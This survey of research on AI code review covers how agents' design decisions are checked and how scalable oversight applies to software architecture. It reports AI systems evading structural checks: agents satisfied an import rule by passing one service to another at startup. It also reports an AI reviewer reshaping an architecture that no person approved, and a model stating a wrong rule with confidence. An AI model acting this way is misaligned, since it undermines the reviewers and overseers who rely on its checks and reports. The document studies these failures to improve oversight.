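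The reviewer's instructions also explain part of the result. Under them, the reviewer could reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and had to treat complexity as feedback. A reviewer could therefore describe a structural flaw accurately and still have to approve the change. Teams that want an AI reviewer to stop bad designs need to specify which design problems are serious enough to block a merge.

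### Rules that nobody wrote down

Even a reviewer who reads every file can't see some flaws, because the code breaks a rule that isn't in any of the files. Zietsman (2026) tested this in three small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that ends too early, in every run.

The second set of bugs broke conventions from particular fields, such as how to calculate an insurance premium for part of a year. At first, the description in each function stated the convention, so Claude could compare the code with it. After Zietsman removed those statements, Claude still caught three bugs every time and a fourth in four of five runs. It never caught the fifth, which estimated an interest rate between two known points with a method that bond markets don't use. That code was normal and tidy, and nothing in it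 suggested another method.

The third experiment used five new functions and four AI reviewers, with five runs each:

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserve for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the trading day for gas begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
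| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function had swapped the reserves for the two types of aircraft. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and called the code correct. No model caught the diagnosis bug in any of its 20 reviews.

Tests written from the rules caught every bug, but this comparison is unfair because whoever wrote the tests knew exactly where the bugs were. The experiments are also tiny, and Zietsman chose the functions to test the idea.

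All these bugs fit in a few lines, so they aren't design-level flaws. But many design-level flaws also depend on unwritten knowledge. The shop's accountant may be the only person who knows that tax depends on the full price, whatever the customer pays with. A published rule might be in a model's training data, but a company's private rule wouldn't be, so AI reviewers would presumably do worse on private rules than on published ones.

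### Combining human and AI reviewers

If people and AI reviewers miss different flaws, a team that uses both should catch more than either would alone. How much more depends on the overlap:

combined detection rate = person's rate + AI's rate − share that both catch

Suppose a person catches 60% of flaws and an AI reviewer catches 80%. If their successes are independent, they overlap on 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of flaws, and together they catch 60 + 80 − 48 = 92%. If the AI reviewer catches everything the person does, together they catch only 80%, the same as the AI reviewer alone.

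Two AI reviewers are likely to miss some of the same flaws because their training overlaps. Two copies of one model learned from the same data, and models from different companies learned from much of the same public code and text. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They also found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

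When a specification is missing, any two reviewers, including a person and an AI, tend to miss the same flaws. If 15 of every 100 flaws break a rule that neither knows, the person's 60 catches and the AI's 80 must all come from the other 85, of which the person misses 25 and the AI misses 5. If those misses are independent, about 25 × 5 ÷ 85 = 1.5 flaws are missed by both, so together they catch about 84 flaws instead of the 92 they would catch if all their misses were independent. A third reviewer who doesn't know the rule could add at most one or two more.

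Several studies let us compare real overlap with these two extremes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a fresh copy of Claude review the material. The other rows in the table come from studies already described. In the row for Shen and colleagues, "caught" means the model rejected the wrong patch.

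| Reviewers | Each alone | Together | If independent | If overlap were complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and Claude Opus 5 (CRBugBench) | 50% and 72% | 82% | 86% | 72% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 (Song) | 37% and 43% | 57% | 64% | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 at medium effort and Haiku 5.5 at high (Shen and colleagues) | 53% and 49% | 62% | 76% | 53% |
| Five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 (Paina and colleagues) | 16% on average | 27% | 58% | 16% |

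In every case, the reviewers together caught more than the better one alone but less than independent reviewers would have. A person and an AI got about 73% of the extra benefit expected from independent reviewers, two models from different companies got 65%, two Claude models got 39%, and repeated runs of one model got 26%. This order would be expected if reviewers with more similar training miss more of the same flaws. If the 73% figure applied to the example above, the combined rate would be about 89%.

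The comparison is rough because each study used different flaws. Some flaws are harder for everyone to catch, so even reviewers with nothing in common will overlap in what they catch and miss. The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs found before and after the merge, so the 50% for people isn't a real detection rate.

Evidence that adding a second company's model helps is also mixed. In Song's experiment, a Claude review paired with a GPT-5.4 review found significantly more than two Claude reviews did (57% compared with 43%), but not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews did, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. On CRBugBench, an agent that combined reviews from three different models caught slightly fewer bugs than one that combined three reviews from the same model.

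None of these studies measured overlap on design flaws, where the information each reviewer has may matter more than who trained it. A colleague who remembers why the tax job exists can catch a flaw that no number of AI reviewers would find from the code alone. An AI reviewer could catch it too if someone gave it the same information in writing.

### When the reviewer changes the architecture

AI reviewers can also make design decisions. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Daniel Sagenschneider had Claude Opus 4.8 add 60 business rules, one after another, to two versions of the same small web application, one built with Spring and the other with OfficeFloor. In the Spring version, the agent typically adds a rule as a few lines inside an existing method. In the OfficeFloor version, it writes each rule as a new function and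 connects it to the others.

The agent worked under five conditions, with ten runs of each version per condition. It received only the request, or also a plea for well-structured code, an automatic quality check or the formula for a structural score. In the fifth condition, a second agent reviewed every change for structure, and the first agent then revised its work. The first four conditions hardly affected how the OfficeFloor code was arranged, but the AI reviewer did:

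| OfficeFloor version, last 12 rules | Request only | With AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes in the most-changed file | 10.6% | 15.4% |
| Share of complexity in the most complex file | 8.6% | 13.5% |

Total complexity stayed about the same. The reviewer had persuaded the first agent to merge related functions, which gradually turned a design made of many small parts into a more concentrated one. No person had asked for or approved this change.

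It isn't clear whether the new arrangement was better or worse. Across all five conditions, another agent could recover slightly more of the rules from the more concentrated Spring version, and changes to it took less work. But the review didn't make the OfficeFloor version easier to change or understand. It also didn't stop the agent from breaking old rules while adding new ones. The code passed every test for the rules so far at 12.5% of the final steps with the reviewer and 32.5% without it, although results varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance.

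Sagenschneider works on OfficeFloor and tested one reviewer design on one application, so we don't know how general the effect is. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the framework. If an AI reviewer suggests a new structure and a coding agent accepts it, a person who sees only the final diff won't know that there was a choice.

### Should agents replace human review?

Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that teams should stop requiring a person to review every change. He gives three reasons. Agents can meet every usual goal of review (finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team informed) faster and more cheaply than people. Human review of agents' code gives little assurance, because reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests, and they can't keep up with the volume. Review also takes up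 10% to 15% of developers' time at large companies.

Under this proposal, an independent agent would review each change. People would step in when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. They would keep control of new architectural choices, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements the agents don't have.

Monperrus answers the objection that only people can keep an architecture coherent by saying that pull-request review never did this reliably. Reviewers mostly comment on small defects and style, Monperrus argues, so teams should protect the architecture through design documents, decision records and separate architecture reviews.

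The claim about finding defects holds up quite well. An agent that catches 64% of the bugs that human reviewers miss is very useful, and agents are improving quickly. On CRBugBench, people and the AI reviewer together catch 82% of the bugs, compared with 72% for the AI alone and 50% for people alone. The benchmark's equal split between bugs that people caught and bugs they missed affects these numbers, but human review alone clearly misses many bugs that agents can find.

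Agent reviews are neither instantaneous nor deterministic, though Monperrus describes them as both. Opus 5 took about ten minutes per review, and in PROBE, one run found on average only about 60% of what another run of the same model found.

Human review does give some real assurance. When METR asked maintainers to judge agents' patches that had passed the tests, they would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged human code. But nearly half of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed say that since AI arrived, their reviews have more often fallen short of what they wanted, so an approval from a busy reviewer may mean much less than one from METR's maintainers.

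Monperrus is partly right about architecture. In the larger study by Paixao and colleagues, developers discussed the structural effect of only 31% of the changes that significantly affected the architecture. But when OpenStack reviewers did raise a problem with the architecture, developers fixed it in 86% of the changes they went on to merge. Pull-request review is an unreliable safeguard, but a team that drops it needs something better in place first. The alternative, discussing design before writing code, is also becoming less common on many teams. Among the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues who had noticed a change in how much authors discuss design with them beforehand, most said they now do it less.

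A bigger problem is that the plan sends architectural decisions to people only if something recognises them as architectural. Agents make many of these decisions as part of ordinary features, without flagging them. The gift-card change, for example, would look like a routine addition to the checkout page. An agent might not report any uncertainty either, just as Claude was confident about the wrong fuel rule every time. If the agent that writes the change and the agent that reviews it both lack the same rule, both would approve the change, and it would never reach a person who knows the rule.

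Human reviewers could easily miss the gift-card change too. The example therefore supports keeping people who know the system involved in changes that touch shared data, trust boundaries or the connections between modules, whether or not an agent asks for help, rather than having a person skim every diff. A program can flag some of these changes, such as a new import between modules, but not the gift-card change.

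*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* is more cautious than Monperrus. It supports merging without human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and recommends that a person make the final decision on the rest. This is sensible, but a change's size is a poor guide to its consequences. For example, the pull request that completed the shop's circular dependency added only one line.

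## Reviewing the design separately from the code

Monperrus proposes that people judge architecture outside pull requests. To do that, they need something other than a diff to review. They can question an architect about a diagram, read a record of one decision, approve an agent's plan, or compare a list of permitted dependencies with the code. Each of these can show connections that a diff leaves out. But a description of a design can be wrong or incomplete, and the code may not follow it.

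### A scenario-based evaluation

*ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000) describes the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed for reviewing a system's design. The aim is to learn where design decisions affect a quality that matters, such as speed or security, so that people can analyse those decisions more carefully (Kazman, Barbacci and colleagues, *Experience with Performing Architecture Tradeoff Analysis*).

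An evaluation team first meets the project's decision makers for about a day. A week or two later, it meets a wider group, including maintainers and users, for about two days. There are nine steps, and the wider group joins for the last three:

1. The team leader explains the method.
2. A manager or customer explains what the system is for and which business goals matter most.
3. The architect presents the design.
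4. The team lists the main design approaches, such as layers or a shared database.
5. The team and the decision makers turn broad goals into specific scenarios and rank them.
6. The architect explains how the design handles the top-ranked scenarios, and the team notes any risks.
7. The wider group proposes more scenarios and votes on them.
8. The architect explains how the design handles the scenarios with the most votes.
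9. The team groups the risks into themes and shows which business goals each theme threatens.

A scenario describes an event, the conditions at the time and a response that people can check. For example, "During normal use, a staff member at one shop requests another shop's order, and the system refuses" is specific enough, while "The shop software must be secure" is too vague. In step 5, the participants group the scenarios by quality, such as security, in a "utility tree". heise online's *Risk analysis with lightweight architecture reviews* shows part of one for the messaging app Threema. The decision makers rate how important each scenario is, the architect rates how difficult it is, and the team concentrates on scenarios that score high on both.

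The scenario about another shop's order requires the architect to explain what keeps the shops' data apart. If that depends on all 200 queries including the right condition, the team can record a risk covering all of them without finding one that lacks it. The team would also record the shared database as a tradeoff point, a decision that affects several qualities at once, because it makes the software cheaper to run but weakens the separation.

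Step 7 gives the team a chance to catch the gift-card flaw. Suppose the shop's accountant attends and proposes a scenario in which a customer pays partly by gift card and the tax total is still correct. With 20 scenarios, each participant gets six votes. If this scenario gets enough votes, the architect has to trace where the tax total comes from, and will probably find the nightly job. But this depends on someone inviting the accountant and someone thinking of gift cards during the evaluation.

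### What evaluations find and cost

*Risk Themes Discovered Through Architecture Evaluations* (Bass, Nord and colleagues, 2006) analysed the final reports of 18 ATAM evaluations, 14 of which covered US government systems. Of the 99 risk themes in the reports, 57 were risks of omission, where nobody had made a decision or done an analysis that the project needed. Another 25 were risks of commission, which came from a questionable decision, and 17 were neither or unclear. Boeing sorted 28 themes from its own evaluations and also found more omissions (16) than commissions (11).

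All the security themes in the SEI's set were omissions. This is encouraging, because code reviewers at Chromium OS missed most of the access-control and input-validation defects that researchers found, and many of those defects are missing checks. But the SEI's omissions also include unclear requirements and poor coordination with other organisations, so many of the 57 themes aren't design-level flaws.

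These records don't include a detection rate, and the systems weren't a random sample, because someone had to think an evaluation was worth paying for. Design reviewers, like code reviewers, tend to find the problems they know how to look for. More than half of the evaluations found performance risks, and Bass and colleagues suggest this was partly because the teams often included performance experts, who tended to look for problems in their own field.

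The best cost figures are older than ATAM. Abowd, Bass and colleagues (1997), in *Recommended Best Industrial Practice for Software Architecture Evaluation*, report that AT&T had done about 300 full evaluations, at an average of 70 staff days each. Project managers thought that these evaluations reduced project costs by 10% on average. At that rate, an evaluation pays for itself on a project of 700 staff days:

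- saving: 10% × 700 = 70 staff days
- cost: 70 staff days

Both figures come from managers' estimates, with no comparison group. Smaller systems needed less work. For example, an earlier SEI method took 14 days on systems of 5,000 to 100,000 lines.

Coding agents make a full evaluation harder to justify on staff time alone. If a team with agents could do the same project in 70 staff days, a 70-day evaluation would double the staff time, and a 10% saving would save only 7 days. Teams would then need much shorter evaluations, or would have to reserve full ones for systems whose failure would be very expensive.

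### Decision records

An architecture decision record is a short document about a single decision. It states what the team chose, why, what it rejected and what follows from the choice. The shop could have had this one:

- **Decision:** the amount_due column holds the full price of an order.
- **Reason:** the nightly tax job adds up this column.
- **Rejected alternative:** a separate column for the taxable price, because the two could drift apart.
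- **Consequence:** gift-card payments go in their own table.

A reviewer who had read this record could catch the gift-card flaw from the diff alone, and an AI reviewer might too. Ghimire and Damian cite work by Su and colleagues in which language models were good at detecting violations of decision records when the decision was visible in the code. But they also cite evidence that decision records are rare in open-source projects, and a record helps only if someone realised at the time that there was a decision to make.

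Agents can write much of this documentation. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a workflow at a large industrial company in which an agent drafts design documents and a person must approve each one. For every decision, the template requires at least one rejected alternative and the reason for rejecting it. Documents written before the new tools were introduced scored only 41% of the maximum on this point.

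The researchers had the agent regenerate 13 human-written documents, and scores improved by a median of 19 percentage points. Some of the improvement came from better templates and more background material. The scores cover qualities such as completeness and consistency, but not whether the design is sound. An agent could presumably fill in the "rejected alternative" section with an option nobody had considered, and the document would still look complete.

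The company's practitioners seemed aware of this kind of problem. Klatt and colleagues interviewed 13 of them, and 11 rejected using the agent's documents without human review. One warned that reviewers might skip the check because the documents look so polished.

### Reviewing an agent's plan

A team can also review a design decision before any code exists. The agent explores the project and writes a plan of the changes it intends to make, which a person corrects or approves. For gift cards, the plan might include the step "subtract the card's value from amount_due". This step is much easier to notice in a ten-line plan than in a diff of several hundred lines, and the team can reject it without throwing away working code.

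It isn't clear how much plan review helps. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), OpenAI's own report on a product that its agents wrote, describes storing plans for complex work alongside the code, with a log of decisions. It gives no figures on flaws that people caught in those plans. In SlopCodeBench, prompting agents to plan first reduced structural erosion somewhat, but nobody reviewed the plans, so the result doesn't show whether review helps.

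A reviewer can also overlook what a plan leaves out. Most of the silent security failures in Bai and colleagues' multi-agent systems first appeared in a plan or design. Teams could require every plan to list what else reads the data it changes and who should be able to see that data. This would prompt the agent to search for the tax job, and the reviewer would have a specific list to check.

Abowd and colleagues point out that poor decisions later in a project can undermine a sound architecture. An agent may also run into an obstacle partway through and solve it in a way nobody approved. Someone therefore has to compare the finished code with the design, and a program can do part of this.

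### The reflexion model

A reflexion model compares the dependencies that a team intended with those in the code. The team draws the modules and the dependencies it expects between them, then assigns each file to a module, often by folder. A tool extracts the imports and calls from the code, groups them by module and sorts the results:

- convergence: a dependency that the team intended and the code contains
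- divergence: a dependency that the code contains but the team didn't intend
- absence: a dependency that the team intended but the code doesn't contain

Take four modules of the shop: billing, orders, notifications and jobs. The team intends billing to use orders and orders to use notifications. It also intends the nightly tax job to get its totals by calling the orders module. After the three pull requests that created the cycle, the tool reports:

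| Dependency | Intended | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing uses orders | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| Orders uses notifications | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| Notifications uses billing | No | Yes | Divergence |
| Jobs uses orders | Yes | No | Absence |

Four modules have 4 × 3 = 12 possible dependencies, and the other eight are neither intended nor present.

The divergence is the import that completed the cycle. Unlike a tool that only looks for cycles, the reflexion model flags this import regardless of the order in which the three imports are added, because it compares each dependency with the design the team intended.

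The absence appears because the tax job reads amount_due straight from the database instead of calling the orders module. The tool can't detect that link, but the missing dependency gives someone a reason to ask where the job gets its data. A list of forbidden imports wouldn't reveal the absence, which shows up only because the team drew the dependency they expected.

When the code doesn't match the intended design, either one could be wrong. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which fewer than half of the violations were gone four months after they were detected, and architects often changed the design model instead of the code. That is reasonable if the model was out of date, but it defeats the purpose of the check if they only wanted to clear the warning.

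### What dependency rules cannot express

Many teams use a simpler check, a list of rules such as "notifications must not import billing", which a program can test on every change. These rules limit which parts of the software may use which others, but they don't cover what the data means or what must happen to it as it moves between them.

A rule like this would miss the shop's other flaws, as Arcan would. The checkout page is allowed to write to the database, and the rule can't require amount_due to hold the full price. The order page is allowed to read orders, whether or not its query includes the condition on shop_id. A strict limit on dependencies could even lead to more copies of the tax rule, because an agent that isn't allowed to import a function can write its own copy.

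A team can sometimes reorganise the code so that a rule does cover the flaw. If only one folder may import the database library, every query has to go through that folder, and developers can enforce the condition on shop_id there once. The tax job would have to call a function in that folder, so the tool could detect the link. Reviewers still have to check that the function is right, but they have one place to look instead of 200.

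Many written rules are also too vague for a program to check. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences stating dependency rules in the context files developers write for agents, but could turn only 176 (49%) into automatic checks.

### Rules that the code never followed

Written designs tend to go out of date as the code changes, but in Ghimire and Damian's study, only about 2.2% of 41,090 statements about file and folder locations were wrong. When a file or folder disappeared, developers or agents corrected 61% of the outdated statements, mostly in the same commit. The study followed each statement for a median of only 1.7 months, so it can't show what happens over several years.

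Of the 184 dependency rules the study checked, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day someone wrote them. For 26 of these, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. One project told agents not to use a certain library in its business code, which already imported that library 107 times.

The real share of broken rules is probably higher. Ghimire and Damian examined 40 of the 129 rules that seemed to hold and found that the checker had missed a violation in 5. If that rate applies to all 129, about 16 more rules were broken, for a total of roughly 49 of 184, or 27%.

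Some of these rules describe a goal. One project's file said the team was removing a user-interface library, and imports did fall from 132 to 74. A rule like this is useful, but it can mislead a reviewer who takes it as a description of the system. It also gives an agent conflicting signals, because the surrounding code repeatedly does what the instructions forbid. Teams can avoid much of this by running each rule as a check on the day they write it, then listing existing violations as exceptions and blocking only new ones.

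### Whether a written design improves agents' code

For Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, agents built a small task-management system from scratch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only the functional requirements in three trials. In three others, it also received a written architecture, which divided the system into services that each kept their own data and communicated by sending events. Another copy of Sonnet 4.6 then judged the results on a scale from 1 to 10:

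| Average score | Requirements only | With architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the architecture | 3.00 | 7.67 |
| Obeys the constraints | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Completeness | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| Code quality | 7.33 | 9.00 |
| Overall | 5.08 | 8.42 |

The overall score rose from 5.08 to 8.42, partly because the first two rows measure how well the agent followed a design it never saw in the requirements-only trials. Code quality is the fairest comparison, and it rose by 1.67 points. That is a useful gain if it holds up, but it comes from three trials per condition and one AI judge that used the same model as the builder.

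The experiment does show that the agent didn't produce this architecture without guidance. In every trial, it put the data in a shared store and didn't build the event system, though all the required features still worked. A team that wants a particular structure therefore has to ask for it.

Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, tested narrower guidance on an existing business system. Before each task, a second agent wrote a "boundary contract" listing the files the coding agent could edit, should only read, had to change or had to leave alone. Across 40 tasks, fully acceptable changes rose from 9 to 18, and unnecessary edits fell from 56 to 22.

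The contract probably helped partly by telling the agent where to look. That may not be the whole explanation, because acceptable changes also rose from 7 to 11 among the 21 tasks where the agent edited at least one of the same files with and without the contract. The pilot used one codebase and one run per task in each condition, and the researchers assessed the changes without running the full test suite.

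Nothing forced the agent to obey the contract, and some runs failed because the contract's boundary was too narrow. For the gift-card change, a contract that listed the tax job as required reading could have prevented the flaw, but one that omitted it might have made the flaw more likely by suggesting that only the checkout file mattered.

### Turning review comments into tests

SWE-Shield found that agents often break constraints even when they know about them, but it relied on the votes of language models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed the finding with tests in *SWE-Gate*. They started with comments where reviewers asked for more than a working fix. An AI system extracted each requirement and looked for code in another project where the requirement would also make sense. It then planted a bug there and wrote one test for the bug and another for the requirement.

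In one task, a program has to report an error when it can't save a certain type of data. The requirement is that the error message must name the type. To show that the two tests measure different things, each task comes with one fix that passes only the first and another that passes both. The researchers inspected all 303 tasks by hand. The agents never saw the tests, but in half of the runs they received the requirement in writing:

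| Model | Fixed the bug, not told | Fixed the bug, told | Met both, not told | Met both, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 41.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 61.7% | 36.3% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 66.7% | 38.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 4.3% |

When agents knew the requirement, 644 of their fixes passed the first test, but 221 of these (34%) failed the second. A written instruction is therefore a weak safeguard by itself, though it helped every model.

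A test that the agent can run should work better than a written specification, because the agent can use it to correct its own mistakes. Canedo cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which agents passed 71.8% of complex tasks when programs checked their work against the design as they went, compared with 43.8% when they had a written specification.

Most of the requirements in SWE-Gate concern error handling or data types, and few have much to do with how a system is divided. This is partly because the researchers discarded comments that they couldn't turn into a test, and "this function belongs in another module" is hard to test by running the program. A dependency rule can catch some of those cases, so it complements the tests.

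### Code that satisfies a rule but not its purpose

An agent can pass a structural check and still build what the check was meant to prevent. In Canedo's experiment, services weren't allowed to call each other directly. When someone commented on a task, the program had to notify the person responsible for the task, but the comment service had no record of who that was. The rule forbade the easy solution, which was to call the task service for that information.

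Some programs got around this by passing one service to another at startup. Neither file imported the other, so the import checker found no violations, but the services were as closely tied as before. In 11 of 90 trials with six models, the checker found no violations but the AI judge gave a score of 5 or less for obeying the constraints. After the rule blocked one solution, the agents found another that passed, perhaps without intending to evade the rule.

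An AI judge can catch some of these cases, but not reliably. Sonnet 4.6's and GPT-5's scores for obeying the constraints correlated only weakly (0.37), and in one trial Sonnet gave a perfect 10 to a program with a forbidden import. It's also hard to say what counts as a violation. The judge marked some programs down because the router, which receives users' requests, coordinated the services. Yet Canedo describes a similar solution, in which the router passed along the missing information, as clean. If a decision record gives the reason for the rule, reviewers can at least judge such a workaround against it.

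### OpenAI's agent-written codebase

Lopopolo's report is the most detailed account here of a team that relies on structural checks instead of human code review. The team started with an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later it had about a million lines of code, all written by OpenAI's Codex agents, and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review these pull requests but didn't have to, and agents did nearly all the reviewing.

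The team divided each business area into six layers, from data types up to the user interface, and allowed dependencies to run in only one direction. Shared functions such as login enter through a single interface. Custom linters (programs that check code against rules) and structural tests reject code that breaks this structure, and the error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem.

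Written guidance alone hadn't been enough. The team first put everything in one large instruction file. It filled up with outdated rules, and agents couldn't tell which ones still applied. The team then replaced that file with one of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. Automatic checks and a separate agent now look for documents that no longer match the code.

The linters weren't enough to keep the code in order either. Agents copied the patterns they found in the codebase, including the bad ones, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Background agents now search for departures from the team's principles and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. A minute is probably too short to review a change to how two modules share data.

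This is a company's account of its own product, with no comparison project and no count of design flaws. It is decent evidence that a small team can enforce the direction of dependencies in a large codebase written by agents. It is much weaker evidence about hidden coupling or insecure data flows. For example, the team requires agents to check the format of data when it enters the system, but an order belonging to another shop would pass that check.

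*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the developer Martin Fowler's website, argues that such checks have limits and should direct people's attention to where it matters most. Lopopolo acknowledges that the team doesn't yet know how well the architecture of a fully agent-written system will stay coherent over several years.

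## What this means for overseeing AI on large design decisions

OpenAI's team left nearly all of its code review to agents, so its engineers were supervising software they mostly didn't read. Research on scalable oversight studies how people can do this well. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and notes that no leading AI lab has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production.

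Most proposals for overseeing AI assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Many also assume that people can divide a judgement too big for one person into smaller ones. Large design decisions are a hard test of both assumptions.

### Is a design easier to check than to produce?

For small, self-contained tasks, checking seems easier than solving. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI models on programming-contest problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of these tasks and correctly judged whether a proposed answer was right 76% to 91% of the time. A model that marked every answer as correct would score only about its solve rate, so the higher judging scores come from real checking.

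These tasks have a definite right answer, and the model has all the information it needs to check it. To check the shop's gift-card change, a reviewer has to find the other code that reads the amount_due column and work out what values that code is written to handle. The agent should have done the same work before it chose the design, so checking the design takes the reviewer little less effort than creating it, apart from writing the code.

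People can supervise an AI that points out specific flaws more easily than one that declares a design sound, because a report of a specific flaw is much easier to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) support having AI assist human evaluators partly because verifying a bug is easier than finding one. If an AI reviewer reports that the tax job adds up amount_due, a person can confirm it by opening one file. If it reports that nothing else depends on the column, the person has to search the whole system to be sure.

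Behaviour is also easier to check than structure. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes "vibe coding", in which programmers judge AI-built software mainly by what it does instead of reading the code. This can catch a missing button, but it won't reveal the shop's sixteen copies of the tax rule, because they behave correctly until the law changes.

### Dividing a design among reviewers

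Suppose a system has 20 modules. Each can interact with 19 others, and counting each pair once gives 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. If each of 20 reviewers reads one module, they read all the code between them, but no reviewer sees both sides of any pair. Larger shares help only slowly:

| How the team divides the system | Pairs that some reviewer sees in full |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 1 module each | 0 of 190 |
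| 10 reviewers, 2 modules each | 10 of 190 (5%) |
| 5 reviewers, 4 modules each | 30 of 190 (16%) |
| 2 reviewers, 10 modules each | 90 of 190 (47%) |
| 1 reviewer, all 20 modules | 190 of 190 |

Most of the 190 pairs probably have nothing to do with each other, but with hidden coupling the team doesn't know which ones matter.

The obvious solution is to review each pair of modules separately. With 20 modules, this requires 190 reviews, so modules are read 380 times in total instead of 20. If each module has 5,000 lines and people read 400 lines an hour, reading everything once takes 250 hours and reviewing every pair takes 4,750. People can't do this, but AI reviewers might. An agent's review cost about $3 in the CRBugBench study. At that rate, reviewing all 190 pairs would cost about $570, and reviewing the 19 pairs affected by a later change to one module would cost about $57. Two full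 modules may cost more to review than a typical pull request, but the total would still be small compared with a developer's salary.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than the price. If 5% of the reviews produce a false alarm, the team has nine or ten to investigate each time it checks all the pairs.

Even a perfect review of every pair of modules could miss a flaw that involves three, such as the shop's circular dependency, where each pair contains a single, sensible import. Twenty modules form 1,140 groups of three, so reviewing each group separately would add six times as many reviews as the pairs need.

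Recursive decomposition can avoid much of this burden by dividing a task into parts, dividing those parts further where necessary, and then combining the answers. Iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the same idea. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that this method combines answers to easier subquestions to build a training signal for a hard question.

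For the shop, 20 reviewers could each list what their module imports, reads and writes. A program could join the lists and find the cycle. It could also detect that the orders module writes amount_due and the tax job reads it, and create a task to check whether both use the column to mean the same thing. The reviewers would read each module only once, and the extra reviews would go to pairs of modules that share something.

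However, this works only if the lists include the right details. If the first reviewer writes "handles payment at checkout" and leaves out the column, nobody creates the task that would catch the flaw. A team can require every list to include shared columns, but it can't specify every kind of detail that might matter. For example, the display name that customers could use to run a script is dangerous because two developers made different assumptions about it, and neither assumption appears in the code. Decomposition is therefore more promising for connections a team knows how to describe than for assumptions nobody has written down.

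### Critique, debate and sandwiching

The shop's sixteen copies of the tax rule might do no harm until nine months after the review, when the law changes and a developer fails to update one of them.

In critique, a second AI system looks for problems and a person decides which are real. For example, the critic could report that changing the tax rate would require edits in sixteen places, and the reviewer could verify this with a search. Critique lets reviewers check how hard a future change would be before anyone has to make it, but only if the critic thinks of the right change.

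In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. One could argue that copies keep the modules independent, and the other that the copies will be hard to keep consistent. The judge can check how many copies there are but has to guess how often the law will change, so a debate can make the tradeoff clearer without settling it.

In consultancy, which is debate without the opposing side, one model argues for its answer and responds to the judge's questions. An agent that defends its own pull request is in much the same position. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate in experiments where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

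Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to test these methods. Non-experts use an AI system to do a difficult task, and researchers compare their results with experts' judgements. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered two sets of hard questions after simply talking to a language model. This worked imperfectly but better than the researchers had expected.

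To test design review this way, researchers could ask junior developers to judge a set of designs with help from an AI reviewer, then compare their verdicts with those of experienced architects. But the students in Mäntylä's experiments had little agreement about structure, and architects might disagree too. The architects would also be judging the designs before anyone knew how well those designs worked.

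Old decisions with known outcomes would make a better standard. For example, Django's developers accepted the distinct() fix and later reverted it. Researchers could show participants a project as it was before such a decision, ask for a verdict, and compare the verdict with what happened. They would need to make sure the AI hadn't learned the outcome in training, which would be difficult with a project as well known as Django.

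### Early experiments with AI critics

The most-cited experiments on critique date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. They are still useful for their methods and for what they left out.

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. The experiment didn't involve code. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without help. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that another person had written to mislead.

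Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they also wrote better critiques, even of their own answers, which is encouraging for oversight. However, the models sometimes detected that an answer was flawed but could not explain the flaw, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models.

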